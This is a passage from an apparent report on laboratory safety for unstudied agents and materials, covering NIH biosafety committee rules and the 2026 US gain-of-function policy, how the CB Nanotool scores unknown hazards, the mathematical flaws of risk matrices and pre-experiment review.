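| NIH and the committee approve before work starts | A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to an important drug that it doesn't acquire naturally | New, emerging or animal-borne agents with no established containment level |
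| The committee approves before work starts | Most genetic modification of group 2 to 4 agents, and gene transfer into human participants | Natural group 3 and 4 agents, and most higher-risk genetic modification |
| One or more members approve on the committee's behalf | Not allowed | Natural group 2 agents, modified group 1 agents and well-characterised cell lines |
| The researcher only notifies the committee | Some lower-risk work, including some with modified plants | No such category |
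| Exempt or outside the rules | Genetic material that is not in cells or viruses and can't enter cells, and most work with the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 | Natural group 1 agents and modified plants |

A scientist may currently need approval to make a small genetic change to a mild pathogen, but NIH's rules don't cover research on a dangerous natural one. The draft would correct this by having committees review both.

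The draft is less clear about which low-risk work it covers. It includes work with "known or potential risk to human health", so someone must first decide whether a modified organism poses such a risk. It isn't obvious whether work with *E. coli* K-12 that is exempt today would need approval from a committee member.

NIH is accepting comments on the draft until 19 October 2026, and slides from NIH (2026) schedule the final policy for autumn 2026. It would take effect six months after publication, so researchers will work under the current Guidelines until at least spring 2027.

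### Whether committees agree with one another

There appears to be no study in which several biosafety committees assessed the same experiment. Without one, nobody can say how often one committee would require level 3 for an experiment that another approves at level 2.

Committees differ in how they work. For example, the current Guidelines don't specify how long an approval lasts, and the VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record a debate about it. Some members thought annual applications were unnecessary because the content rarely changed, while others worried about losing track of high-risk studies. The committee chose three years for most work and one year for studies that need screening for possible misuse. Another committee could reasonably have chosen differently, though the draft would set a maximum of three years for everyone.

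Researchers now have more material for comparing committees' decisions because NIH began requiring institutions to post the approved minutes of committee meetings held from June 2025 (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). But minutes from different institutions usually concern different experiments, and a committee with a better-equipped laboratory might be right to allow something that another refuses.

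### New US rules on the most dangerous research

A separate set of US rules covers gain-of-function research, which gives an agent new or stronger properties. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for a replacement policy within 120 days.

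The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces an approach based on lists with one based on risk. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment or changing which species it infects. The government won't fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. If the research only has the potential to produce one, an independent federal body must review the project before an agency can fund it.

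Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this case-by-case review because no number of lists could cover everything that biologists might do. The argument applies well to uncharacterised agents, which are unlikely to be on any list. However, principal investigators must state in writing, before they apply for funding, whether their work could have one of the seven outcomes. The test is whether experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts may have little basis for judging an agent that nobody has studied.

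The policy partly makes up for this by requiring investigators to keep reassessing their work. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. Investigators who fail to recognise and report an unexpected case could lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. This should make researchers more watchful, but it could also discourage them from studying unfamiliar agents at all.

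Other specialists worry that the restrictions will stop useful research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, saw promising steps in the 2025 order but also a threat to research needed for pandemic preparedness (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, 2025). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a similar concern about the new policy among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

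Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remain paused for now, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government has until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until mid-November to publish guidance for institutions. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review groups and begin training researchers to recognise this kind of work.

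## Control banding when toxicity is unknown

Chemists who make a new compound, like biologists who work with an unstudied virus, must choose protections before anyone knows how harmful the material is. For familiar chemicals, an industrial hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposures) measures how much is in the air a worker breathes and compares the result with an occupational exposure limit, the concentration that experts consider acceptable at work. A new compound has no such limit, so even an accurate measurement wouldn't show whether the air was safe.

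Control banding is a way to choose protections for a material that has no occupational exposure limit. The user assigns the material to a hazard group, estimates how much exposure the task could cause, and looks up the combination in a grid. The grid matches each combination to one of a few fixed sets of controls, such as a fume hood or a sealed enclosure.

Nanoparticles, which have at least two dimensions under 100 nanometres (nm), are hard to measure usefully. Paik, Zalk and Swuste (2008) explained in *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment* that scientists had not agreed whether the mass, number or surface area of the particles matters most. Common instruments also counted larger particles, up to ten times the 100 nm limit.

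### From drug companies to small businesses

Drug companies began banding in the 1980s because their workers handled potent new compounds that had little toxicity data. They sorted compounds into five hazard categories, each with its own equipment and procedures. *Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?* (Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci, 2016) traces the idea back further, to chemical companies that banded the risk of explosions and large releases at their plants.

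Britain adapted the method for businesses without a hygienist. The law required them to assess the risks of their chemicals, and small and medium-sized firms employed about 90% of the workforce, according to Zalk (2008). In 1999 the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, published COSHH Essentials, named after the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health regulations. The user enters the product's standard hazard warnings, the amount used and how easily it becomes airborne as dust or vapour. COSHH Essentials then recommends general ventilation, local extraction, containment or calling a specialist.

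COSHH Essentials depends on someone having already assigned those warnings. A tool for new materials also needs a rule for missing information.

### How the CB Nanotool scores a task

Paik and colleagues built such a rule into the CB Nanotool, a spreadsheet for the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The user scores a task from 0 to 100 for severity and again for probability. If a factor is unknown, it gets 75% of its maximum points.

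Severity is scored on 13 factors. Eight concern the nanomaterial and account for 70 points. The other five concern the parent material, the same substance in its ordinary bulk form.

| Severity factor | Highest rating | Lower ratings | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface reactivity | High: 10 | Medium: 5; low: 0 | 7.5 |
| Particle shape | Tube or fibre: 10 | Irregular: 5; compact or spherical: 0 | 7.5 |
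| Particle diameter | 1–10 nm: 10 | 11–40 nm: 5; 41–100 nm: 0 | 7.5 |
| Solubility | Insoluble: 10 | Soluble: 5 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial causes cancer, reproductive harm, mutations or skin harm (four factors) | Yes: 7.5 each | No: 0 | 5.625 each |
| Exposure limit of the parent material | Strictest limits: 10 | Fewer points for looser limits | 7.5 |
| Parent material causes the same four harms (four factors) | Yes: 5 each | No: 0 | 3.75 each |

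Fibres score highly because asbestos is harmful and carbon nanotubes have inflamed rats' lungs. Diameter matters because particles of 1–10 nm have a more than 80% chance of settling somewhere in the airways, compared with about 20% for particles of 41–100 nm.

The probability score is mainly about how much material could get into the air.

| Probability factor | Highest rating | Lower ratings | Unknown |
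|---|---|---|---|
| Amount used | Over 100 mg: 25 | 11–100 mg: 12.5; up to 10 mg: 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Dustiness or mistiness | High: 30 | Medium: 15; low: 7.5; none: 0 | 22.5 |
| People doing the task | Over 15: 15 | 11–15: 10; 6–10: 5; 1–5: 0 | 11.25 |
| Frequency | Daily: 15 | Weekly: 10; monthly: 5; less often: 0 | 11.25 |
| Duration | Over 4 hours: 15 | 1–4 hours: 10; 30–60 minutes: 5; less: 0 | 11.25 |

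The only exception to adding up the scores is a task that produces no dust or mist, which goes into the lowest probability band whatever its other scores.

The two scores then give a risk level (RL) from 1 to 4.

| Probability of exposure | Low severity (up to 25) | Medium severity (up to 50) | High severity (up to 75) | Very high severity (over 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (up to 25) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
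| Less likely (up to 50) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Likely (up to 75) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Probable (over 75) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

RL 1 means general ventilation, RL 2 a fume hood or other local extraction, RL 3 containment such as a glove box, and RL 4 seeking specialist advice.

### One powder before and after a toxicity result

Suppose three researchers spend two hours a week handling 50 mg of a new, very dusty nanopowder. They know its particles are spherical and about 20 nm across, but nothing about its toxicity or parent material.

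The severity score is 65: 5 points for the diameter, none for the shape and 60 for the eleven unknowns. The probability score is 62.5: 12.5 for the amount, 30 for dustiness, 10 for frequency and 10 for duration. The powder is therefore rated "high" for severity and "likely" for probability, so the researchers need containment.

The table below shows how test results would change the answer. For comparison, it includes a case Paik and colleagues describe, in which nobody knows anything about an operation except that it involves nanoparticles. The other figures follow from their points.

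| Test results for the nanomaterial | The new powder | Nothing else known |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 65, containment | 75, containment |
| It causes cancer | 66.9, containment | 76.9, specialist advice |
| It doesn't cause cancer | 59.4, containment | 69.4, containment |
| It causes all four harms | 72.5, containment | 82.5, specialist advice |
| It causes none of the four | 42.5, fume hood | 52.5, containment |

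A completely unknown operation scores exactly 75, the top of its band, so any bad result raises it to RL 4. The new powder's score is further below the top of its band, so the researchers could learn that it causes cancer, mutations, reproductive harm and skin damage, and the spreadsheet would still assign the same containment.

This happens because an unknown factor already has three-quarters of its maximum points. An unfavorable finding can add only the remaining quarter, while a favorable one can remove all the points already assigned. Containment is a strong control, so the recommendation may well be adequate, but a laboratory that had just learned all this about a powder should still call a specialist. Paik and colleagues tell users to check the result with expert judgment.

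*Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool* (Zalk, Paik and Swuste, 2009) later added asthma to the list of harms and reduced the points for the others to make room. The revised points lead to the same controls in every row of the table, with all five harms counted in the last two rows.

Even without more toxicity data, a fume hood would be enough if the researchers could handle the powder as a liquid suspension that gave off little mist, because the probability score would then fall to 40.

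### Exposure bands and chemical safety levels

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) published a different method, called occupational exposure banding, in 2019. It focuses on the hazard and doesn't suggest controls, as Safety+Health's *A look at control banding* explains. The method assigns each substance a range of air concentrations, typically spanning a factor of ten, with lower ranges for more toxic substances. A hygienist can compare a measurement with this range, so it can serve as a rough substitute for the missing exposure limit.

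But someone has to have studied the substance. *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles* (Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues, 2018) reports that NIOSH's 2017 draft covered nanomaterials only when there were enough toxicity data on the material or its parent. For the powder with eleven unknowns, the method would have very little data to use.

The American Chemical Society has two tables for assigning its four chemical safety levels, and they place new materials at different levels. The table based on chemical data puts "unknown toxicities" in level 3, along with chemicals whose exposure limits are below 10 parts per million. The more descriptive table, which the society's task force preferred, puts "novel hazards" in level 4.

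A chemist with a new compound could therefore defend either Level 3 or Level 4. Level 3 requires a fume hood, a lab coat and a written procedure that a peer has reviewed. Level 4 adds ventilation designed for the operation and a flame-resistant coat, and the supervisor has to review the procedure.

The two entries are consistent if "unknown toxicities" refers to missing toxicity data for otherwise familiar work. A chemist who makes an untested compound by a well-understood reaction could start at level 3. If the reaction or equipment is also new, level 4 is the safer choice. Either way, first-time work still needs a more detailed assessment, such as a what-if analysis.

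The data table handles other unknowns worse. It puts a substance with no known chronic toxicity in level 1 for that hazard, and chemicals with "no known incompatibilities" in level 2 for reactivity. A compound made last week fits both descriptions simply because nobody has studied it. A user who follows the wording literally will be cautious about the compound's unknown acute toxicity but not about its unknown chronic toxicity.

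### How often the tools choose the right control

Most tests of the CB Nanotool compare the controls it recommends with a hygienist's recommendations. The first test covered five operations at two US national laboratories. Three already had the control assigned to their scores, and a furnace for growing carbon nanotubes had a stricter one. The fifth operation, weighing and milling ceramic nanoparticles, was done in a fume hood, but its score required containment.

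Zalk and colleagues added 27 activities in 2009. Eastlake and colleagues, who worked for NIOSH and its contractor, combined both sets in their systematic review:

| CB Nanotool compared with the hygienist's control | Activities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 19 | 59.4% |
| Stricter | 9 | 28.1% |
| Less strict | 4 | 12.5% |

The four cases where the CB Nanotool was less strict than the hygienist matter most, because they could leave someone exposed. In one of them, staff cut, ground and polished samples of materials that included carbon nanotubes. The hygienist had recommended local extraction, but the tool called only for general ventilation because it rated exposure as extremely unlikely. Grinding makes dust, so the hygienist's choice looks better, although the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

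Several of the stricter answers were for handling waste, and staff often couldn't say exactly what the waste contained. Eastlake and colleagues think the points for unknowns made these answers stricter.

The hygienists' choices are also a weak standard. They set the original controls without taking measurements, and the papers don't explain the choices. In the 2009 study, an expert who had helped design the tool worked with the hygienists on the scores, so the scoring was not independent of the tool's makers. Eastlake and colleagues rated the evidence as very low quality.

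Measurements are more informative, and *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* (2019) reports them for 28 activities at two research institutions, where staff used real-time monitors, filters and microscopes. In every case, the controls kept exposure within established limits or background levels. This is the best evidence for the CB Nanotool, but two of the study's three authors created the tool. The study also can't show that background levels are the right target for a material of unknown toxicity.

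COSHH Essentials has a longer and more mixed record. Eastlake and colleagues describe a study in which its results agreed with a certified hygienist's evaluations 65% of the time. Other researchers found that it predicted measured exposures fairly well, except that small quantities of volatile solvents, which are common in research laboratories, could produce more vapour than expected. Jones and Nicas (2006) studied vapour degreasing and bag filling, and found so many cases of too little control that they urged employers to test the installed equipment.

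Different tools can also give different recommendations for the same material. Dunn and colleagues applied eight tools to nanoscale silica, titanium dioxide, silver, carbon nanotubes, graphene and cellulose, assuming that a few workers handled about 50 g of dry powder a day. The recommendations were generally at least as strict as proposed exposure limits for these materials would require. But several tools assigned the strictest control to all six materials, which doesn't help a laboratory decide where to spend its money.

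*A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* examined four tools, including the CB Nanotool, and found that their hazard and exposure ratings differed from one another and from experimental data. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the inputs. For example, most of the tools that use dustiness as an input have no criteria for telling "medium" from "high", so Dunn and colleagues had to set their own cut-offs.

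### The default for ignorance is a policy choice

No experiment shows that an unknown property should get 75% of the points. Paik and colleagues considered 100% but thought it would be too cautious and would burden the people managing the work.

The grid makes this choice more important than it looks. If unknowns earned 50%, a completely unknown operation would score 50 for both severity and probability, and general ventilation would be enough. At 75% it needs containment, and at 76% it needs a specialist. So the number that Paik and colleagues chose is the highest whole percentage that lets a laboratory start work on a complete unknown without calling one. (Grids have other mathematical faults, which affect risk ratings generally.)

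The French and international-standard tools can instead start from the parent material's hazard band and move the nanomaterial up one or more bands. A Dutch expert told Zalk and colleagues that many companies in the Netherlands accepted no exposure because the effects were so uncertain. Zalk and colleagues reply that the 75% rule satisfied most of the experts they consulted. Majority expert opinion is a reasonable way to settle a policy question, as long as users know that the rule is a policy choice. A laboratory could choose to give an unknown fibre the full 10 points.

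Assigning points for the number of workers is another judgment. Someone is more likely to be exposed when more people do the work, but working alone does not reduce the dust a student breathes in. Zalk and colleagues defend these points for Livermore, which has many researchers, and suggest that smaller organisations redistribute them.

### Explosions, growing batches and adjusted scores

The CB Nanotool assesses health hazards, and none of its 18 factors covers fire or explosion. A user could easily assume that a recommended fume hood protects against every danger. Wetting a powder lowers its score because less of it gets into the air, but the explosive that the students at Texas Tech wetted still detonated. The American Chemical Society's data table includes fire and reactivity, and laboratories using a tool that omits them need to assess those hazards separately.

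Work can also drift into a different band without anyone noticing. The society warns about this "procedure drift" and recommends reviewing the banding plan every year. An annual review may be too slow for a group that changes its experiments every week, so the guide also calls for reassessment whenever the process changes.

Even that won't always help, because some changes don't affect the score. The CB Nanotool gives 25 points to any amount over 100 mg, so the ceramics group in the first study, which used up to 60 g in a day, got the same points as a group using 101 mg would have. Paik and colleagues chose these ranges for small-scale research and say that manufacturers would need different ones.

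A user who dislikes the result can also look for inputs to change. Zalk and colleagues describe a worker who was grinding and shaping a nanomaterial product and needed a control the facility couldn't afford. The worker immediately considered which probability factors to adjust. This could have been legitimate, because using less material or doing the task less often would have reduced the exposure. The hygienist instead measured the particles in the air, found no more than background levels, and kept the existing controls.

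Zalk and colleagues see this case as favouring the method because the scores gave the worker and the hygienist a common way to discuss the risk. They also cite a survey in which 65% of companies working with engineered nanomaterials did no risk assessment. A rough band would be an improvement for those companies, even if a good hygienist could do better.

Drug companies check a recommended control by installing it and running the process with a harmless powder, such as lactose, that they can easily detect if it escapes. A research laboratory could do the same before opening a new compound. The test would show how well the enclosure works, but not how much leakage of the real compound would be dangerous.

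Missing toxicity data remain the main obstacle. *25 years of research and regulation*, a July 2025 review, draws on NIOSH's comparison of the tools and describes them as apparently protective but not yet validated. It calls for more workplace measurements, more inhalation studies and more exposure limits that regulators accept.

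## Risk matrices and their errors

A risk matrix looks much like the CB Nanotool's grid, but laboratories use it to decide which hazards need attention first. The rows are categories of likelihood, the columns are categories of severity, and each cell holds a risk rating, often coloured from green to red. The American Chemical Society put one in an appendix to its 2015 guide so that institutions could identify their most dangerous work.

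### How a laboratory matrix works

The user scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4, then multiplies the scores. A hazard that isn't in the laboratory gets a likelihood of zero.

| Likelihood | No injury (1) | Minor injury (2) | Moderate to life-changing injury (3) | Life-threatening injury (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 90–100% (4) | 4, low | 8, high | 12, critical | 16, critical |
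| Likely, 50–90% (3) | 3, low | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, critical |
| Possible, 10–50% (2) | 2, low | 4, low | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Rare, 1–10% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, low | 4, low |

Each rating calls for a response:

- Low: the risk is acceptable, so monitor and manage it.
- Medium: the risk is tolerable, but take corrective action and consider more controls.
- High: the risk is tolerable only with strict controls and oversight.
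- Critical: the risk is intolerable, so reduce it and involve senior management.

The society's own examples show a problem with this grid. One laboratory measures the acidity of hundreds of groundwater samples a day, so a spill is very likely but would hurt nobody. Another uses a cyanide bath once a month, so an accident is unlikely but could kill someone. If the spill is rated almost certain and the cyanide accident rare, both score 4, which counts as "acceptable". The society admits that most people wouldn't call a potentially lethal activity low risk, and offers a second version that gives severity more weight.

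The likelihood scale has no row between 0% and 1%, so a one-in-10,000 chance of death has to share a row with a one-in-ten chance. The appendix also doesn't give a period for the percentages. A 2% chance of an accident per run is "rare", but over 50 runs the chance of at least one accident is 64%, which is "likely". Similarly, an experiment with ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of a life-threatening injury, would have ten low ratings but a 40% chance of at least one such injury.

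### How few hazards a matrix can rank

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The simplest possible grid shows why the fraction is so small. Put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1, define risk as one multiplied by the other, and cut both scales at 0.5. This makes four cells:

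- In the high cell, both values are above 0.5, so the risk is at least 0.25.
- In the low cell, both are below 0.5, so the risk is at most 0.25.
- In the two medium cells, one value is above 0.5 and the other below, so the risk can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

A risk matrix is certain to put two hazards in the right order only if one is rated high and the other low. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of one pair in eight. In the remaining pairs, the two hazards either share a rating or could be in the wrong order.

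Cox uses the term "range compression" for what happens when a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to place 12 infections from blood transfusions in a matrix. The risks they rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. A manager who saw only the green rating would have no reason to deal with one before another.

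As Cox points out, a rating category isn't a sound basis for allocating money between controls. Suppose two hazards are both correctly rated medium, but a cheap relief valve would nearly eliminate one while the other needs a new ventilation system. The valve is the obvious first purchase, but the matrix doesn't show this.

### The conditions for consistent colours

Cox also set three conditions that a matrix must meet to be at least roughly consistent with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them in detail.

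1. Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell is a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell.
2. Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a hazard straight from green to red.
3. Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green.

The third condition is limited to red and green because no matrix can meet it in full. On a graph, points of equal risk form a curve that slopes downward, since a less likely hazard can carry the same risk if it is more severe. The edges of cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curves cut across cells and some equal risks must end up with different colours.

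The conditions allow only one colouring of a three-colour grid with three or four equal divisions on each axis. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave some green points above it and some red points below. The bottom row and left column must be entirely green, because both contain hazards with a likelihood or severity near zero, and therefore a risk near zero, however high the other value is. With four divisions, the four cells at the top right are red, the bottom row and left column are green, and the rest are yellow.

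Many designers don't follow these rules. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a study of English hospitals in which 99 hospitals used a five-by-five grid filled with the same products from 1 to 25, but divided those numbers into colours differently, producing 28 different matrices. Two hospitals could therefore agree on a hazard's likelihood and severity but give it different colours.

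The rule about the bottom row is hard to accept in a laboratory because it rates a rare but lethal hazard green. The rule is mathematically right because the row includes events that almost never happen. The proof doesn't strictly apply to the American Chemical Society's "rare" row, which officially starts at 1%, but it does apply once people use that row for everything below 10%.

### A smaller risk with a higher rating

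Risk matrices have poor resolution, and the few rankings they give can also be unreliable. Cox showed that these rankings can be worse than random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely.

Take the four-cell grid again, and suppose that all the hazards lie on a line where likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Rating |
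|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | Medium |

Hazard B gets the higher rating because its severity is over 0.5, although its risk is about a third smaller. A laboratory that addressed hazards in order of rating would spend its money on B first.

The matrix misranks every pair of hazards on the line that it rates differently, not just A and B. Risk along the line is severity × (0.75 − severity), which peaks in the middle, at hazard A, and falls towards both ends. Hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 have both values under 0.5, so they rate low, but they have risks between 0.125 and 0.14. The other hazards on the line rate medium and have risks below 0.125. Every low-rated hazard is therefore a greater risk than every medium-rated one. If hazards are spread evenly along the line, the matrix gives no ranking for 56% of pairs and the wrong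 ranking for the other 44%, whereas tossing a coin would give the right ranking half the time.

We know less about how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues chose transfusion infections because the severe ones are rare, and they found a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between frequency and severity. But on their grid, which used logarithmic scales (each category ten times the last), the infections rated medium were greater risks than those rated low. They found a reversal only after adding hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data, and concluded that the problem was real but limited in this case. I would use a more cautious phrase than Cox's "worse than useless", because a reversal needs a particular arrangement of hazards, though users of a matrix usually can't tell whether they have it.

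### Why new experiments make these errors worse

Likelihood and severity are probably negatively correlated wherever people have already worked on safety. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, risk management makes serious accidents rarer. Researchers planning a new experiment have the same effect when they remove hazards that look both likely and severe. The remaining hazards are mostly frequent but minor, or rare but severe, as in Cox's example.

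There are also no frequency data for an experiment that nobody has run, so the laboratory's choice of likelihood row is a guess. If runs are alike and independent, it takes 29 without an accident to be 95% confident that the chance of an accident per run is under 10%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is under 1%.

A finished risk matrix doesn't show whether a rating was a guess. If a reaction could kill someone, and the likelihood of that might be anywhere from 1% to 90%, its rating on the American Chemical Society's first grid could be low, high or critical. The assessor has to pick one cell, and it looks the same as a cell chosen after hundreds of runs. A very low estimate also depends on the analysis behind it being right.

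Severity can be just as uncertain. A runaway reaction might crack a flask or sever a hand, so its severity rating depends on whether the assessor scores the typical outcome or the worst one. Cox argues that nobody can categorise uncertain consequences objectively, and that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

The students at Texas Tech believed their explosive was safe when wet, so they would probably have scored a detonation as "rare". Even with the maximum severity of 4, the 10-gram batch would then have counted as a low, acceptable risk.

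### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many matrices label their rows only with words. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, asked 100 engineering and safety students to rate such words on a scale from 0 to 100. They discarded 16 booklets with many unreasonable answers, mostly from students whose first language wasn't English.

The remaining 84 students gave "unlikely" an average of 24.6, with a standard deviation of 13.3, so ratings of 12 and 37 were both quite ordinary. Their averages also fit badly with the American Chemical Society's percentages:

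| Label | Society's range | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 10–50% | 59.4 |
| Likely | 50–90% | 66.0 |
| Almost certain | 90–100% | 81.4 |

All three averages fall in the society's "likely" range, which shows what could happen if someone copied the grid's labels and left out the percentages. The students saw only the words, so the result doesn't show that they would misuse the grid itself. A US military standard has a similar problem, since students' ratings of its five likelihood labels clustered around only three levels.

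Printing the percentages helps, but people can still let severity affect their choice of row. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in two studies with 363 weather forecasters in Southeast Asia (*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, 2024). The forecasters read the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flood damage, and clicked a cell in a four-by-four warning matrix. They tended to choose a higher-likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones, even when the stated probability was the same. In the main study, the difference was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

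A forecaster who deliberately overestimates the likelihood of a deadly storm counts the harm twice, because the severity column already accounts for it. Someone reading the warning can't tell how much the forecaster raised the estimate. Erring upward may still be sensible, since underestimating a deadly storm does more harm than overestimating it.

### Experiments on reading a matrix

Readers also make mistakes when they interpret risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public, using imaginary flood risks. The matrices had five likelihood rows from the UK's National Risk Register, each covering probabilities about five times higher than the last.

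In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. They did well on basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, with averages of 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on 18 questions that required them to compare the sizes of risks:

- Logarithmic matrix: 7.75
- Standard matrix: 7.60
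- Text: 7.21
- Square matrix: 7.20

Only the logarithmic matrix was significantly better than text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels and the key. Some people saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which reflect the real steps between categories. The explanation of each category was either in a separate key or built into the axes or text. The average scores, again out of 18, were:

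| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, built-in key | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Logarithmic matrix, built-in key | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, built-in key | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Sutherland and colleagues recommend a redesigned grid that combines the steeper labels, the growing cells and the built-in key. It had the highest score, but most of the gain came from the labels. They raised the overall average from 7.61 to 10.39, and the improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the labels. The grid itself contributed little, since a text with the same labels and a separate key did almost as well.

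Even the best group got only about 60% of the questions right. Most participants had no experience of matrices, and they looked at only one or two risks at a time. Trained laboratory staff might do better. The researchers had already placed each risk in its cell, so the experiments tested only whether people understood a rating. For evidence on how well people place hazards themselves, Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Ball and Watt in which students used a matrix to rate unprotected drops in public places from photographs. The students' ratings were inaccurate and inconsistent.

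### The case for keeping the matrix

Matrices remain popular for practical reasons. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that they produce timely results in a workshop, keep participants on track and present complicated information concisely. He also thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues criticise matrices but would also keep them, provided people treat the ratings sceptically and never use a rating as the decision itself.

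Filling in a risk matrix as a group can reveal disagreements worth discussing, such as when one person rates a hazard "rare" and another rates it "likely". But this doesn't justify multiplying the scores afterwards, and a team could have the same discussion during a what-if analysis. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

### Three alternatives

One alternative is to write down a probability range instead of choosing a word. In the example above, hazard B has a severity of 0.6. If its likelihood is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.4, its risk is between 0.03 and 0.24. Hazard A's risk of 0.14 falls inside that range, so the estimates don't show which hazard is worse. A single matrix cell would have hidden this. The range needs a unit, such as "per run", and people must be free to give probabilities below 1%.

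Laboratories that still want categories can make each likelihood and severity category ten times the one before it, and add the scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose one hazard is in likelihood row 1 and severity column 4, and another is in row 3 and column 2. The second is a hundred times more likely and a hundredth as severe, so the risks are equal. Adding gives both hazards 5, while multiplying gives them 4 and 6. The scores will still be wrong if the likelihoods and severities are guessed badly.

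A rule that puts severity first relies less on guesses about likelihood. The American Chemical Society's second grid scores severity as 1, 5, 10 or 20, which raises the rating of a rare, life-threatening hazard from low to high. Under this grid, the Texas Tech batch would have needed strict controls and oversight even if the students had still thought a detonation unlikely. This approach suits new experiments in which a physical limit, such as a small quantity, caps the possible harm, but it is less suited to an unstudied virus, whose severity is also unknown.

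The rule doesn't correct the ranking error in Cox's example, since it would still favour B over A. It reflects a judgement many people would accept, that a rare death deserves more attention than its share of the expected harm. But nearly everything in some chemistry laboratories could kill someone, so a long list of high ratings may not help anyone choose between them.

The third alternative is to add "unknown" as a category. The society's grid has a row for hazards that aren't present but none for hazards whose likelihood nobody can estimate. The CB Nanotool gives points for unknowns, but its total doesn't show how many of the points came from them. A separate category would keep the unknowns visible and could have its own response, such as a smaller trial or advice from a specialist before work begins.

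No study appears to have tested whether this works. Researchers might mark everything unknown to avoid thinking about it, or mark nothing unknown because the extra steps would delay them. A laboratory could discourage both by asking them to write down what they don't know and which measurement would settle it.

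## Review before an experiment starts

A written record of what nobody knows about an experiment is useful only if someone reads it. The experimenters who wrote it are poorly suited to review it because they share the plan's assumptions and usually hope to hear that it is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that lead to it. This applies as much to protesters who expect danger as to scientists who expect safety.

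In a pre-experiment review, someone other than the plan's author examines the plan before anyone authorises the work. An institution that sets one up has to decide which experiments need review, who the reviewers are, how independent they should be, and whether they can refuse approval. Reviewing every experiment overloads the reviewers, but reviewing only dangerous work requires someone to recognise the danger first. A close colleague understands the experiment but is less independent. People can also ignore a reviewer who has no power to refuse approval, as often happened to the safety office at Texas Tech.

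### The Department of Energy's safety cycle

The US Department of Energy is responsible for a network of national laboratories, where scientists do everything from routine chemistry to particle physics. The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) sets out one cycle for all of this work:

1. Define the work: turn the goal into tasks, and allocate people and money.
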